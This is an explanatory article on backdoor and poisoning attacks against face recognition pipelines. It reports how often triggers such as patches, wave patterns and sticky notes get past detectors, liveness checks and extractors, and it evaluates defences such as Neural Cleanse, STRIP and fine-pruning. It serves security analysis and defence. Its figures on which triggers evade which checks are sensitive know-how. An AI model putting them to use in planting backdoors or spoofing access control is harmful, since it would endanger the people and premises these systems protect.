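Most published success rates for backdoors come from tests of a single model. In a deployed system, a trigger has to get through the face detector, the alignment step and the antispoofer before it reaches the feature extractor. *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) measures how often triggers get that far. An IEEE conference on secure machine learning accepted a revised version, *SoK*, for 2026.

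The researchers combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 pipelines and tried 15 attacks, with at most one tampered model in each pipeline. They tested the pipelines on 4,096 photographs of 256 people from the public CelebA-Spoof dataset. Half showed live faces and half showed fakes. They used the fakes to test tampered antispoofers and the live faces for everything else.

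As in the all-to-one attacks on extractors, Tomas enrols with the trigger, and Ruth later shows it to pass as him.

### The survival rate

Le Roux and colleagues combine the results of the three models into a survival rate:

survival rate = (share of triggered faces detected) × (share passed as live) × (share of pairs matched)

The detection figure is average precision, a standard score for detectors, which the researchers treat as the share of faces found. The last figure is the false match rate for pairs of different people who both show the trigger.

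The paper gives the most detail on a pipeline that uses MobileNetV1 as the detector, AENet as the antispoofer and MobileFaceNet as the extractor. In one test, the attacker has put a backdoor in the extractor that is triggered by a small patch of random colours. The detector finds 99.0% of the triggered faces, the antispoofer passes 20.5% of those, and the extractor matches 97.8% of the remaining pairs. The survival rate is therefore 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. The same kind of backdoor succeeded 100% of the time when the researchers tested the extractor alone.

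The formula counts detection and liveness only once, but a match needs two photographs, one from enrolment and one from the door. This is reasonable if Tomas can keep trying until the system enrols him. If both photographs had to pass at the first attempt, and the two results were independent, the rate would be (0.990 × 0.205)² × 0.978, or about 4%.

Ruth may also get several attempts. If each had an independent 19.8% chance of success, she would get in within five attempts about 67% of the time. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because the person, patch and light would be the same.

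### Tampering with the detector, the antispoofer or the extractor

These are the main results for that pipeline. The last column shows the survival rate after replacing AENet with the other antispoofer, MobileNetV2. The wave is a faint striped pattern across the whole face.

| Tampered model and trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
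| Detector, misplaced landmarks, wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector, misplaced landmarks, opaque patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Detector, false face, wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Detector, false face, opaque patch | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% | 1.9% |
| Antispoofer, wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Antispoofer, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
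| Antispoofer, small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Antispoofer, optimised patch | 99.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Extractor, wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Extractor, small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| None, computed patch over the eyes (FIBA) | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

The highest rate comes from a detector that misplaces a face's landmarks when the trigger is present. The alignment step relies on these landmarks, so it produces a badly positioned picture. Le Roux and colleagues describe the change as a 30-degree rotation, but the formula in their appendix uses an angle of 0.3, which is about 17 degrees if they meant radians. The formula also rotates the coordinates around the corner of the picture rather than the face. In a 640 by 640 pixel picture, this would move a landmark from the centre, at (320, 320), to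 about (211, 400), a distance of 135 pixels. The measured error was similar, at 125.7 with the trigger, compared with 14.7 without it. Such a large shift probably pushes much of the face out of the aligned picture, leaving the extractor with few features to tell Ruth from Tomas.

In the false face attack, the detector learns to report the trigger itself as a face. The pipeline then crops out the trigger and compares it with the trigger from Tomas's enrolment. The two crops show the same pattern, so even an untampered extractor matches them almost every time. A system at a door might stop this attack by processing only the largest face in the picture, since it would then probably ignore the trigger, which measured only 64 by 64 pixels.

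With a tampered antispoofer, the wave trigger raised the share of fakes passed as live from 14.4% to 97.7%. The untampered extractor then matched most pairs because it extracts similar features from different faces when the wave is present. The glasses trigger also causes false matches, probably because the glasses cover the eyes.

The survival rate understates the danger of a tampered antispoofer. The small patch has a survival rate of only 1.2% because it doesn't make the extractor confuse two people. But Ruth could hold up a printed photograph of Tomas with the patch on it. The extractor would correctly recognise his face, so the patch would only have to fool the antispoofer. The patch raised the share of fakes that AENet passed from 18.8% to 43.3%, and the share that MobileNetV2 passed from 14.9% to 73.6%. Tomas could have enrolled normally, without knowing about the attack.

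Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the extractor isn't the most useful model to attack. In the pipeline with AENet, this holds for the wave and for triggers that someone could wear or carry, since the glasses reached 52.5% and the extractor's small patch only 19.8%. But their warning about detectors depends heavily on the rest of the pipeline. Replacing AENet with MobileNetV2 as the antispoofer cut the landmark attack from 93.4% to 0.9%, because MobileNetV2 passed only 1.6% of the misaligned faces. Across all 20 pipelines, the first version of the paper reports averages of 36.5% for misplaced landmarks and 74.8% for the false face, both with the wave.

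Compared with AENet, which passed 96.0% of ordinary live faces, MobileNetV2 also passed fewer, at 85.4%, so about one employee in seven would have to try again with it.

### Why patches fail at the liveness check

AENet passed 96.0% of live faces without a trigger but only 20.5% of those with the extractor's small patch. Le Roux and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that antispoofers learn to treat unnatural texture and sharp edges as signs of a printed photograph or a screen, and the patch, a square of random colours, has both. AENet passed 79.4% of faces with the wave, which changes the face more gradually.

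If so, the protection is accidental, because nobody trained the antispoofer to detect triggers. It might accept a plain object that looks natural beside a face.

The optimised patch fails for another reason. The attacker computes it to strongly activate one neuron in the antispoofer, much as Liu and colleagues computed their trigger. When the researchers gave triggered faces directly to the tampered antispoofer, it passed all of them as live. In the pipeline with AENet, it passed 7.0% of fakes with the patch and 7.9% without it, so the trigger had no useful effect.

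Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment destroys the fine pattern when it rotates and rescales the face. They didn't test this separately, but it is consistent with Pasquini and Böhme's finding that moving or shrinking a trigger can greatly reduce its effect. The plain patch was also less effective in the pipeline, where only 43.3% of fakes with the patch passed, compared with a 100% success rate against the antispoofer alone.

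The FIBA row involved no model tampering, and its survival rate was 23.6%, slightly higher than for the tampered extractor with the small patch. An attacker who can compute a FIBA patch therefore gains little in this pipeline by tampering with the extractor, except a less conspicuous patch.

### What an untampered pipeline does

The table of results doesn't give a survival rate for triggered faces in a completely untampered pipeline, which would show how much of each result comes from the backdoor, but the other rows allow an estimate. The untampered detector found 94.2% of faces with the wave, the untampered antispoofer passed 79.4% of them, and the untampered extractor matched 89.6% of pairs in the antispoofer test. Multiplying these rates gives about 67%, compared with 71.3% for the tampered extractor.

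The estimate is rough because the extractor's figure comes from photographs of fakes, while the other figures come from live faces. Still, it suggests that the backdoor added little to the wave's effect on MobileFaceNet. For another extractor, IRSE50, the same calculation gives about 16%, compared with 35.9% after tampering. The small patch depends much more on the backdoor, since its estimated survival rate with an untampered MobileFaceNet is below 1%.

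Even without a trigger, the pipelines also match different people more often than a secure system should. MobileFaceNet matched 3.7% of pairs of different people, IRSE50 matched 0.7%, and RobFaceNet matched about 14%. The revised tables label these figures as false rejection rates, but the first version labels them as false match rates, and only that label fits the numbers. NIST's draft guidelines call for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which is 370 times lower than MobileFaceNet's. A stricter threshold would also reduce matches between triggered pairs, but the published results don't show by how much.

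One tampered extractor, a GhostFaceNetV2 model from a master face experiment, failed so badly in the pipeline that any operator would notice: it matched about 99% of pairs of different people, with or without the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that alignment adds something to every picture, such as grey padding, that activates the backdoor. They write that the model performed normally when tested alone, which is true of its 98.9% accuracy on LFW but not of its results on the harder collection IJB-B. There it rejected 99.1% of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 16.7% for the untampered model. A company could therefore have found the problem before installation by testing the model on IJB-B.

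Some systems also check picture quality before the liveness check. In a preliminary test with such a filter, the survival rate of the extractor's small patch rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. The filter can't have caused this rise. Without it, the antispoofer passed 20.5% of all detected faces. The filter let through 90.3% of faces, so removing the rest could raise the antispoofer's pass rate to at most about 23%, but the reported rate is 59.4%. Something else must have differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether a quality filter helps the attacker or the operator.

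### Sticky notes and printed patterns

For the main benchmark, the researchers added the triggers to existing photographs digitally, so the detector received clean triggers that no camera had photographed. They also ran some small tests with real objects.

The most informative experiment used a beige sticky note as the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues photographed a hand-held note 20 times from different angles, cut the note out of each picture and pasted the cutouts, with random changes, onto training photographs. The resulting MobileFaceNet backdoor succeeded every time on digital pictures. They then photographed ten volunteers nine times over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of different people for each day, and ran the pictures through a pipeline that included AENet.

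About 70% of same-day pairs passed the full pipeline, so at least about 70% of the faces must have passed the liveness check. Only 20.5% passed it with a digital patch of random colours. This supports the idea that an antispoofer is less likely to reject a face with a plain object, although the two tests used different people and cameras.

When the two photographs came from different days, the rate fell to about 20%. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in lighting and other conditions. The lower figure is more realistic, because an insider would normally enrol on one day and the attacker would arrive on another. The note also failed when a hand covered two or more of its sides, when someone drew on it, or when squeezing it made the light fall unevenly.

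The researchers printed the detector triggers on white paper. The false face attack survived more than 95% of the time, but this figure applies only if the insider and the attacker both manage to use the pattern with the system, so it may leave out failed attempts. The landmark attack had the highest rate in the digital tests but was unreliable in front of a camera. The detector flickered between correct and misplaced landmarks, and the researchers couldn't compute a survival rate.

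### Poisoning a liveness check without visible triggers

In the tests of whole pipelines, the attacker poisons the antispoofer by relabelling fakes as live, and someone inspecting the training pictures could notice the wrong labels. The attack in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* leaves every label correct. The attacker chooses one fake as the trigger, such as a particular face on a phone screen, and uses a neural network to hide features of that fake in photographs of live people. The photographs look almost unchanged, but an antispoofer trained on them should learn to accept the chosen fake as live.

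This would suit an attacker who has a picture of Tomas and wants to show it at the door. The picture itself is the trigger, so it needs no patch, and the extractor would correctly recognise Tomas.

The researchers tested two antispoofers, STDN and PatchNet, on two public video collections. They took each trigger from the collection they weren't using for training. The error in the table is the average of two rates: the highest rate at which any type of fake passed as live and the rate at which the antispoofer rejected live people.

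| Collection and antispoofer | Poison rate | Chosen fake accepted | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 100% | 2.56% | 1.98% |
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 100% | 12.68% | 19.06% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 43.33% | 8.37% | 8.00% |

At a poison rate of 50%, the attack on STDN succeeded almost 100% of the time, but the published figures show the error rising by half, from 12.68% to 19.06%. A careful operator might notice that increase, although the paper's text describes the error as hardly changed. The PatchNet result on SiW is stronger because the chosen fake always passed and the average error didn't rise.

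The main weakness is the high poison rates. An attacker who can replace half or more of the training photographs practically controls the dataset, so the attack suits a dishonest data supplier better than an outsider who contributes a few pictures. Even at an 80% poison rate, the chosen fake passed less than half the time on OULU-NPU. The experiment also tested the antispoofer without a detector before it or an extractor after it.

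### Evidence from systems in use

None of the researchers who planted these backdoors, including Unnervik, reports finding one in a deployed biometric system. A search of incident reports, court records and manufacturers' disclosures would provide stronger evidence than this, which doesn't rule out a backdoor that is undiscovered or that a company has kept secret.

A successful attack might also leave little trace. If Ruth entered as Tomas, the log would show an ordinary visit by Tomas. To detect the intrusion, the operator would have to notice that Tomas was somewhere else or compare the log with camera footage. Even then, the operator might blame an ordinary recognition error and miss the backdoor because no one suspected the model.

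Evidence for simpler attacks is much easier to find. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that a printed photograph of the owner unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) tested by the British consumer organisation Which? since October 2022. The share unlocked was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

In an earlier round of testing, described in IET's *Face unlock systems on smartphones tricked with printed face picture*, 19 of 48 phones accepted even pictures from an office printer on plain paper. Many phones are vulnerable because they use an ordinary camera that can't measure depth. Apple's Face ID senses depth, which generally protects iPhones from flat pictures, according to Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers*. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use an ordinary camera with more secure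 software, and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series also passed the test, although the S25 series had failed.

Manufacturers told Which? that they intended the weaker systems for convenience. Fairphone said Android blocks financial apps from using the phone's face unlock, and Motorola's phones require a code after a restart or more than four hours idle. But Speight points out that a thief who unlocks the home screen could still read messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords.

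A phone test records whether a photograph could fool each model of phone, not how often an attempt succeeds, and an office system may have a better antispoofer, so the test can't predict the failure rate of an office door. The pipelines studied by Le Roux and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Without a trigger, the tampered AENet models accepted between 7.9% and 21.0% of fakes. If an untampered model accepted a similar share, Ruth could get past the liveness check with a photograph of Tomas about as often as the small patch survived the whole pipeline, without needing a tampered model or an accomplice.

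Better liveness checks would change this comparison. A depth sensor can reject a flat photograph, but Ruth's own face has normal depth even when she wears a trigger. A backdoor in the extractor could therefore remain useful after printed photographs stop working.

### Would official tests reveal a trigger?

NIST runs public evaluations of face recognition. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the developers can't see, such as visa and police pictures. It reports false match rates and how often the software fails to match photographs of the same person. These tests can show that an algorithm is inaccurate or works less well for some groups of people. Like a company's own test on clean photographs, they would normally miss a backdoor unless the tampering had reduced ordinary accuracy.

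A backdoor may do little damage to an extractor's ordinary accuracy, as the results for ResNet50 show. Le Roux and colleagues tested it with the same kinds of measures that NIST uses. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the untampered extractor rejected 10.6% of genuine matches and the tampered one rejected 11.0%. At 1 in 1,000, the tampered extractor did slightly better, rejecting 5.4% compared with 5.8%. The tampered extractor still matched different people every time they both had the trigger.

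A NIST result also applies only to the software the developer submitted. A customer may receive a different version, or an intruder may replace the model after the test.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, has a similar limit. Testers present a selection of fakes, such as prints, screens and masks, and report the share of each type that passes and the share of genuine users the system rejects. A tampered antispoofer can reject nearly all of these fakes and still accept one with the trigger. To expose the attack that leaves the labels correct, testers would have to try the attacker's chosen fake or one very like it. The tests are still useful for checking defenses against printed photographs, which are a much more common threat.

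### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a suitable level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pretrained components). A tampered teacher or extractor would fall under model poisoning. The article also covers adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or set a maximum attack success rate, so its effect will depend largely on technical standards and on how authorities interpret "appropriate".

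These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

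A face recognition system at an office door may not be covered even then. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Its introductory text excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity to unlock a device or give secure access to premises. A camera that identifies people in a crowd would normally count as high-risk, but a door system to which employees deliberately present their faces probably would not. If the door system is not high-risk, Article 15 would not require the company to check a downloaded face model for poisoning, although the company could still demand such checks in its contract with the supplier.

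## Tests of methods for detecting and removing backdoors

Tests on ordinary photographs normally miss a backdoor, so researchers have developed methods that look for its side effects in the training photographs, inside the model or in the model's outputs for altered pictures. Each method relies on an assumption about those side effects. Most of the assumptions come from attacks with pasted patches on closed-set classifiers, and the results are less reliable for worn objects and inherited backdoors.

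### Neural Cleanse

To make an untampered classifier mistake every employee for Tomas, someone would normally have to change a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor aimed at Tomas, changing only the pixels under the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method whose developers include all four inventors of the latent backdoor, searches for such shortcuts. For each name t on the classifier's list, a program looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

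Σ_x ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

As in the latent backdoor formulas, A(x, m, Δ) is the photograph x with the pattern pasted in. The first term is small if the classifier f assigns every altered photograph to t. The second is small if the mask covers little of the photograph, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The program then checks whether one name needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Suppose the patterns for five people cover 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 80, which have a median of 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, gives about 14.8. The last pattern's anomaly score is 80/14.8, or about 5.4, and any score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. This pattern is also an approximate copy of the trigger, which the company can use to train the model to ignore the real one.

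### STRIP

STRIP checks each submitted image for triggers by blending it with several random photographs of other people and recording how the classifier's predictions change. An ordinary face is hard to recognise after blending, so the predictions vary. But a trigger such as a bright printed square remains visible in every blend, so the classifier keeps predicting the target's identity.

Entropy measures how much the answers vary:

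H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

In a simplified version that counts only the names returned, p_i is the share of blends that receive name i. If eight blends of Ruth's ordinary picture receive four names twice each, the entropy H is 2. If she shows the trigger and all eight blends receive Tomas's name, H is 0. The operator chooses a threshold and treats any picture with entropy below it as suspicious. A higher threshold catches more triggers but also stops more employees.

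### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

These two methods look for poisoned photographs in the training data. Genuine photographs labelled "Tomas" should activate neurons that respond to his face, and poisoned ones neurons that respond to the trigger. Activation clustering groups the photographs under each label by their neuron outputs and looks for a group of poisoned ones.

Spectral signatures uses the direction in which the features under one label vary most. If h(x) is the list of features for a photograph, μ is the average list for that label and v is the direction, with length 1, the photograph's score is

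((h(x) − μ) · v)²

Suppose eight genuine photographs have the features (1, 0) and two poisoned ones have (1, 5). The average is (1, 1), and the features vary only in the direction (0, 1). Each genuine photograph scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 16, so deleting the photographs with the highest scores removes the poisoned ones. The company then trains a new model on the remaining photographs.

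In this example, the method deletes the poisoned photographs because they are in the minority. If there were two genuine photographs and eight poisoned ones, the average would be (1, 4), the genuine photographs would score 16, and the method would delete them instead.

### Fine-pruning

A backdoor may use neurons that are idle when the model processes ordinary photographs. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed removing these neurons and then fine-tuning the model, which means training it briefly on clean photographs. The company runs its clean photographs through the model, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on clean photographs has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

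Fine-tuning alone can fail to remove the backdoor because clean photographs may not activate the neurons that respond to the trigger. A neuron's output is max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If z is −3 for every clean photograph, the output is always 0 and stays at 0 when the weights change slightly, so training on clean photographs gives no signal to change them. If the trigger raises z to 5, the neuron still activates and the backdoor still works.

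The face test used DeepID, the network in the poisoning experiments by Chen and colleagues, with 1,283 people and pasted sunglasses as the trigger. The researchers also tested models for spoken digits and traffic signs:

| Model in the fine-pruning tests | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning alone | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
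| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy on faces was 97.8% before and after both treatments, a good result for the defender. But fine-tuning alone also removed the backdoor, so the face test doesn't show that pruning adds anything. The evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning comes from the other two models. The traffic sign figures are harder to interpret because that attack was designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a chosen one.

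The fine-pruning study by Liu and colleagues also describes an attack that defeats pruning when it is the only defense. The attacker trains a clean model, removes its idle neurons and plants the backdoor in those that remain. He then puts the removed neurons back as decoys, with their bias terms lowered so that they stay idle and the company prunes them first. In the face test, accuracy on clean photographs had fallen below 23% by the time pruning reduced the attack's success. Fine-tuning still removed this backdoor completely, because ordinary photographs activate the neurons it uses, so training can change them.

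### Results with worn objects

Wenger and colleagues tested four of these methods on models with sunglasses, bandanas and other real objects as triggers, using a poison rate of 25%. They trained one model for each of ten targets and left out the earrings, which had worked poorly as a trigger. The table gives the share of tampered models that Neural Cleanse identified. For STRIP, it gives the average share of triggered pictures found, and for the other methods, the average share of poisoned photographs found.

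| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Outlined tattoo | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse detected six of the ten models backdoored with dot stickers and none of those backdoored with tattoos or bandanas. Wenger and colleagues don't give a specific reason for these failures. The method looks for a small shortcut, which a large trigger such as a bandana doesn't create. That may explain part of the result, but the tattoos were small. Another likely reason is that a real object looks different in each photograph, so the model may not have learned to respond to any single small pattern that the method could find. Wenger and colleagues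 also don't report how often the method flags untampered models, so the 60% detection rate for dot stickers is hard to judge.

STRIP missed most triggered pictures because worn objects fade when blended with another face. A thin tattoo doesn't stand out in a blend the way a bright square of random colours does. The researchers set the threshold so that STRIP would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary pictures. At that setting, somebody wearing the bandana would get past the check 61% of the time. If 500 office employees each passed the camera once a day, there would be about 25 false alarms a day.

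Activation clustering did worse than random selection. It flagged between 58% and 74% of the clean photographs but at most 54% of the poisoned ones. Suppose the company started with 428 clean photographs and 143 poisoned ones, and the method performed at its best, flagging 58% of the clean photographs and 54% of the poisoned ones. Deleting everything it flagged would leave about 180 clean photographs and 66 poisoned ones, raising the poison rate from 25% to about 27%.

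Wenger and colleagues explain that worn objects and ordinary faces activate largely the same neurons, perhaps because the model's features already represent such real objects. They measured the correlation between neuron outputs for clean and triggered pictures, where 1 means the outputs rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer and from 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer.

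Their explanation doesn't account for all the results. Activation clustering found almost the same share of poisoned photographs for sunglasses and the filled-in tattoo, even though sunglasses had the lowest correlation in the fully connected layer and the tattoo had the highest. The high poison rate may also have contributed. The target had about 43 genuine training photographs and 143 poisoned ones, so a method that looks for a small group of outliers could delete the genuine ones, as in the example with two genuine photographs and eight poisoned ones.

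Spectral signatures detected 43% of the 143 poisoned photographs, but retraining without them reduced the attack's success by less than two percentage points. About 82 poisoned photographs remained, which would be a poison rate of about 16% if no clean ones were removed. The small reduction is consistent with the earlier finding that poison rates of 15% to 25% were enough for a working backdoor.

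The researchers didn't test fine-pruning because it requires clean photographs for further training, which they assumed the company didn't have. An employer could often get these by photographing its staff again under supervision, so the researchers left out one of the more practical defences.

### Results with latent backdoors

Neural Cleanse can't check a tampered teacher model for a latent backdoor, because it tests only the labels a model already has and the target isn't yet one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore ran it on the student model, using the student's training photographs. For an ordinary backdoor, the method can produce a pattern resembling the real trigger. Here the pattern looked very different, so the company would not have learned what trigger the attacker was using.

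Yao and colleagues suspect that the method fails because it searches from the pixels to the final name, while the latent backdoor ends at an internal layer. This explanation seems incomplete, because once the student has learned to recognise the target, the real trigger does make it output the target's name, and that trigger covers only 4% of the picture. The method may have found a different pattern that worked as well. Yao and colleagues don't give an anomaly score, so it is unclear whether the company could at least have used the method to tell that something was wrong.

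Fine-pruning was no more useful. Applying it to the teacher had no noticeable benefit. On the student, the attack success rate began to fall only after 25% of the neurons were removed, and the defence eventually reduced clean accuracy to below 11.5%. In contrast, when the trigger was pasted sunglasses, fine-pruning removed the backdoor without any loss.

The latent backdoor's design probably explains the difference, because a triggered face that imitates the target's features must activate many of the same neurons as the target's real face. The company can't remove those neurons without damaging ordinary recognition. Fine-tuning presumably left the early layers frozen, since retraining them removed the backdoor completely in another test.

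Yao and colleagues also tried blurring each picture before the student processed it, since blurring might disrupt the computed pattern that the trigger depends on. This reduced the attack success rate faster than it reduced clean accuracy, but getting the success rate below 20% took so much blurring that clean accuracy fell below 65%.

Methods that search the training data can't help the student's owner, because the student was trained only on genuine photographs. The attacker's altered photographs were used to train the teacher. Activation clustering would need those photographs, which an attacker has no reason to publish.

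### Backdoors designed to survive removal

*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Venom, a method that makes existing backdoors harder to remove. The attacker first trains a clean model and chooses ten neurons that respond consistently to genuine pictures of the target, preferring those that also help the model recognise other people. The attacker then trains the tampered model so that triggered pictures activate those neurons in the same way as genuine pictures of the target.

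Each of these neurons is a filter that produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the picture. The attacker divides each grid by its overall length before comparing the triggered picture's grid with the genuine one's, so the comparison depends on where the filter responds rather than how strongly. If a genuine picture gives (3, 4) and a triggered one gives (4, 3), dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the differences add up to 0.4. If training changes the triggered result to (6, 8), dividing by 10 gives (0.6, 0.8), and the difference is zero.

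They tried this on a model that recognised 500 people, with 14 photographs of each person. These are the results for a plain BadNets patch and for the same attack strengthened with Venom:

| Attack and defence in the tests by Zhao and colleagues | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch, no defence | 83% | 92% |
| Plain patch, fine-pruning | 11% | 90% |
| Plain patch, fine-tuning alone | 3% | 95% |
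| Strengthened attack, no defence | 87.71% | 91.53% |
| Strengthened attack, fine-pruning | 75.82% | 88.73% |
| Strengthened attack, fine-tuning alone | 41.22% | 92.60% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the plain-patch backdoor and raised clean accuracy by three percentage points, which is among the most encouraging results for an employer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the defences worked well because the model had so few photographs of each person that it easily lost the backdoor. Many employee systems also have few photographs per person, so the defences may work well on them too.

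This result depends on the attacker not preparing for the defence. Fine-tuning still cut the strengthened attack's success rate by more than half, but left it at 41%, which is far too high for a system that controls a door. An attacker must control the whole training process to use Venom, so a dishonest publisher could use it, but an employee who can only add photographs could not. Both tampered models were noticeably less accurate than an untampered one, which identified every test photograph correctly. Zhao and colleagues describe the face test as preliminary.

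Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used everyday objects and traffic signs. In one set, they applied eight defences to eight attacks and found an average success rate of 41.76% for the original attacks and 71.03% for the strengthened ones. Neural Cleanse classified six of the eight strengthened models as clean. They suggest that small random changes to a model's weights might damage the backdoor more than ordinary recognition, but they did not test this, and the right amount of change would be difficult to determine.

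Two other face experiments also found that these defences can fail. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) used changes to an attribute of the picture as triggers. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time throughout 30 rounds of fine-tuning on half of the clean training photographs. However, the fine-tuning changed only the final, fully connected layer of a ResNet-18, so it was a much weaker defence than retraining the whole model. Pruning made the attack less successful but greatly reduced accuracy on clean photographs.

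Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of Li and colleagues' simulated coloured-light attack, but the rate remained relatively high. With the pruning setting the researchers considered a reasonable compromise, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time with colourless stripes and 80% with coloured ones, less than ten percentage points below the rates in their main simulation.

### Methods for worn triggers and open-set systems

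In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2021), Raj, Pal and Arora designed a method to identify which worn object activates a backdoor in a face recognition model. The method's top five guesses included the correct object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. An operator who knew the object could ban it at the door while replacing the model.

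An approach from 2025 uses vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to look for triggers in pictures of faces. Such a model could detect a printed square without access to the recognition model's weights or training data. Sunglasses and bandanas are harder to judge because many people wear them for ordinary reasons. Rejecting every picture with an accessory would inconvenience employees who wear glasses or head coverings.

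Open-set systems need different methods because a feature extractor has no list of names for Neural Cleanse to search. Unnervik and colleagues propose comparing the extractor with a second one. Two extractors usually produce different embeddings (lists of numbers) for the same face, even if both work well, so the operator first uses clean photographs to find a translation from one extractor's embeddings to the other's. If a face's translated embedding later doesn't match the other extractor's embedding, one of the two extractors may have a backdoor.

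Suppose each embedding had two numbers and the translation swapped them. For Ruth's face without the trigger, the extractor under test gives (0, 1), which translates to (1, 0). The second extractor gives (0.96, 0.28), so the cosine similarity is 0.96. When Ruth puts on the trigger, the backdoor makes the extractor under test give (1, 0), which translates to (0, 1). The second extractor has no backdoor and still gives about (0.96, 0.28), so the similarity falls to about 0.28 and the operator can reject the picture.

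The operator can make this comparison without knowing the trigger or having the original training data, but it depends on the second extractor responding differently to the trigger. A patch that causes similar errors in untampered extractors, such as the one in the FIBA enrolment attack, might go unnoticed. Poor light or an unusual angle could also make two untampered extractors disagree, so setting the threshold again means balancing missed attacks against false alarms.

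### Safeguards for companies

Le Roux and colleagues point out that defences often depend on assumptions about the attacker or the task. They make recommendations for organisations that use face recognition and demonstrate a defence that acts while a feature extractor is being trained. Only the organisation that trains the extractor can apply this kind of defence. A company that downloads the finished model would have to ask the supplier whether such a defence was used, and would need some reason to trust the answer.

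They found that one tampered model can compromise a whole pipeline, so a company should ask where the detector and antispoofer came from, as well as the extractor. If the publisher provides a cryptographic hash of each model file, the company can check that nobody replaced the file after publication. This check doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned photographs.

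The company can use some safeguards without detecting the backdoor. It can supervise enrolment and insist on a bare face, require a badge as well as a face, or retrain the early layers of a downloaded teacher model if it has enough photographs.

The choice of method also depends on who holds the necessary photographs and models:

| Method | What it needs | Who usually has this |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The classifier's weights, its list of names and some clean photographs | The company that owns the finished classifier |
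| STRIP | Clean photographs and the classifier's answers to blended pictures | The company operating the system |
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | All the training photographs, including the poisoned ones, and the model's internal outputs | The organisation that trained the model |
| Fine-pruning | The model's weights, clean photographs and the ability to train a model | A company with some technical expertise |
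| Retraining early layers | The model's weights and many clean photographs | A company with a large photograph collection and enough computing power |
| Checking pictures with a vision-language model | The incoming pictures and a separate vision-language model | The company operating the system |
| Comparing two extractors | Clean photographs, embeddings from both extractors and a second extractor without the same backdoor | A company that can obtain extractors from independent sources |
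| Defence during training | Control of the training process | The organisation that trains the extractor |
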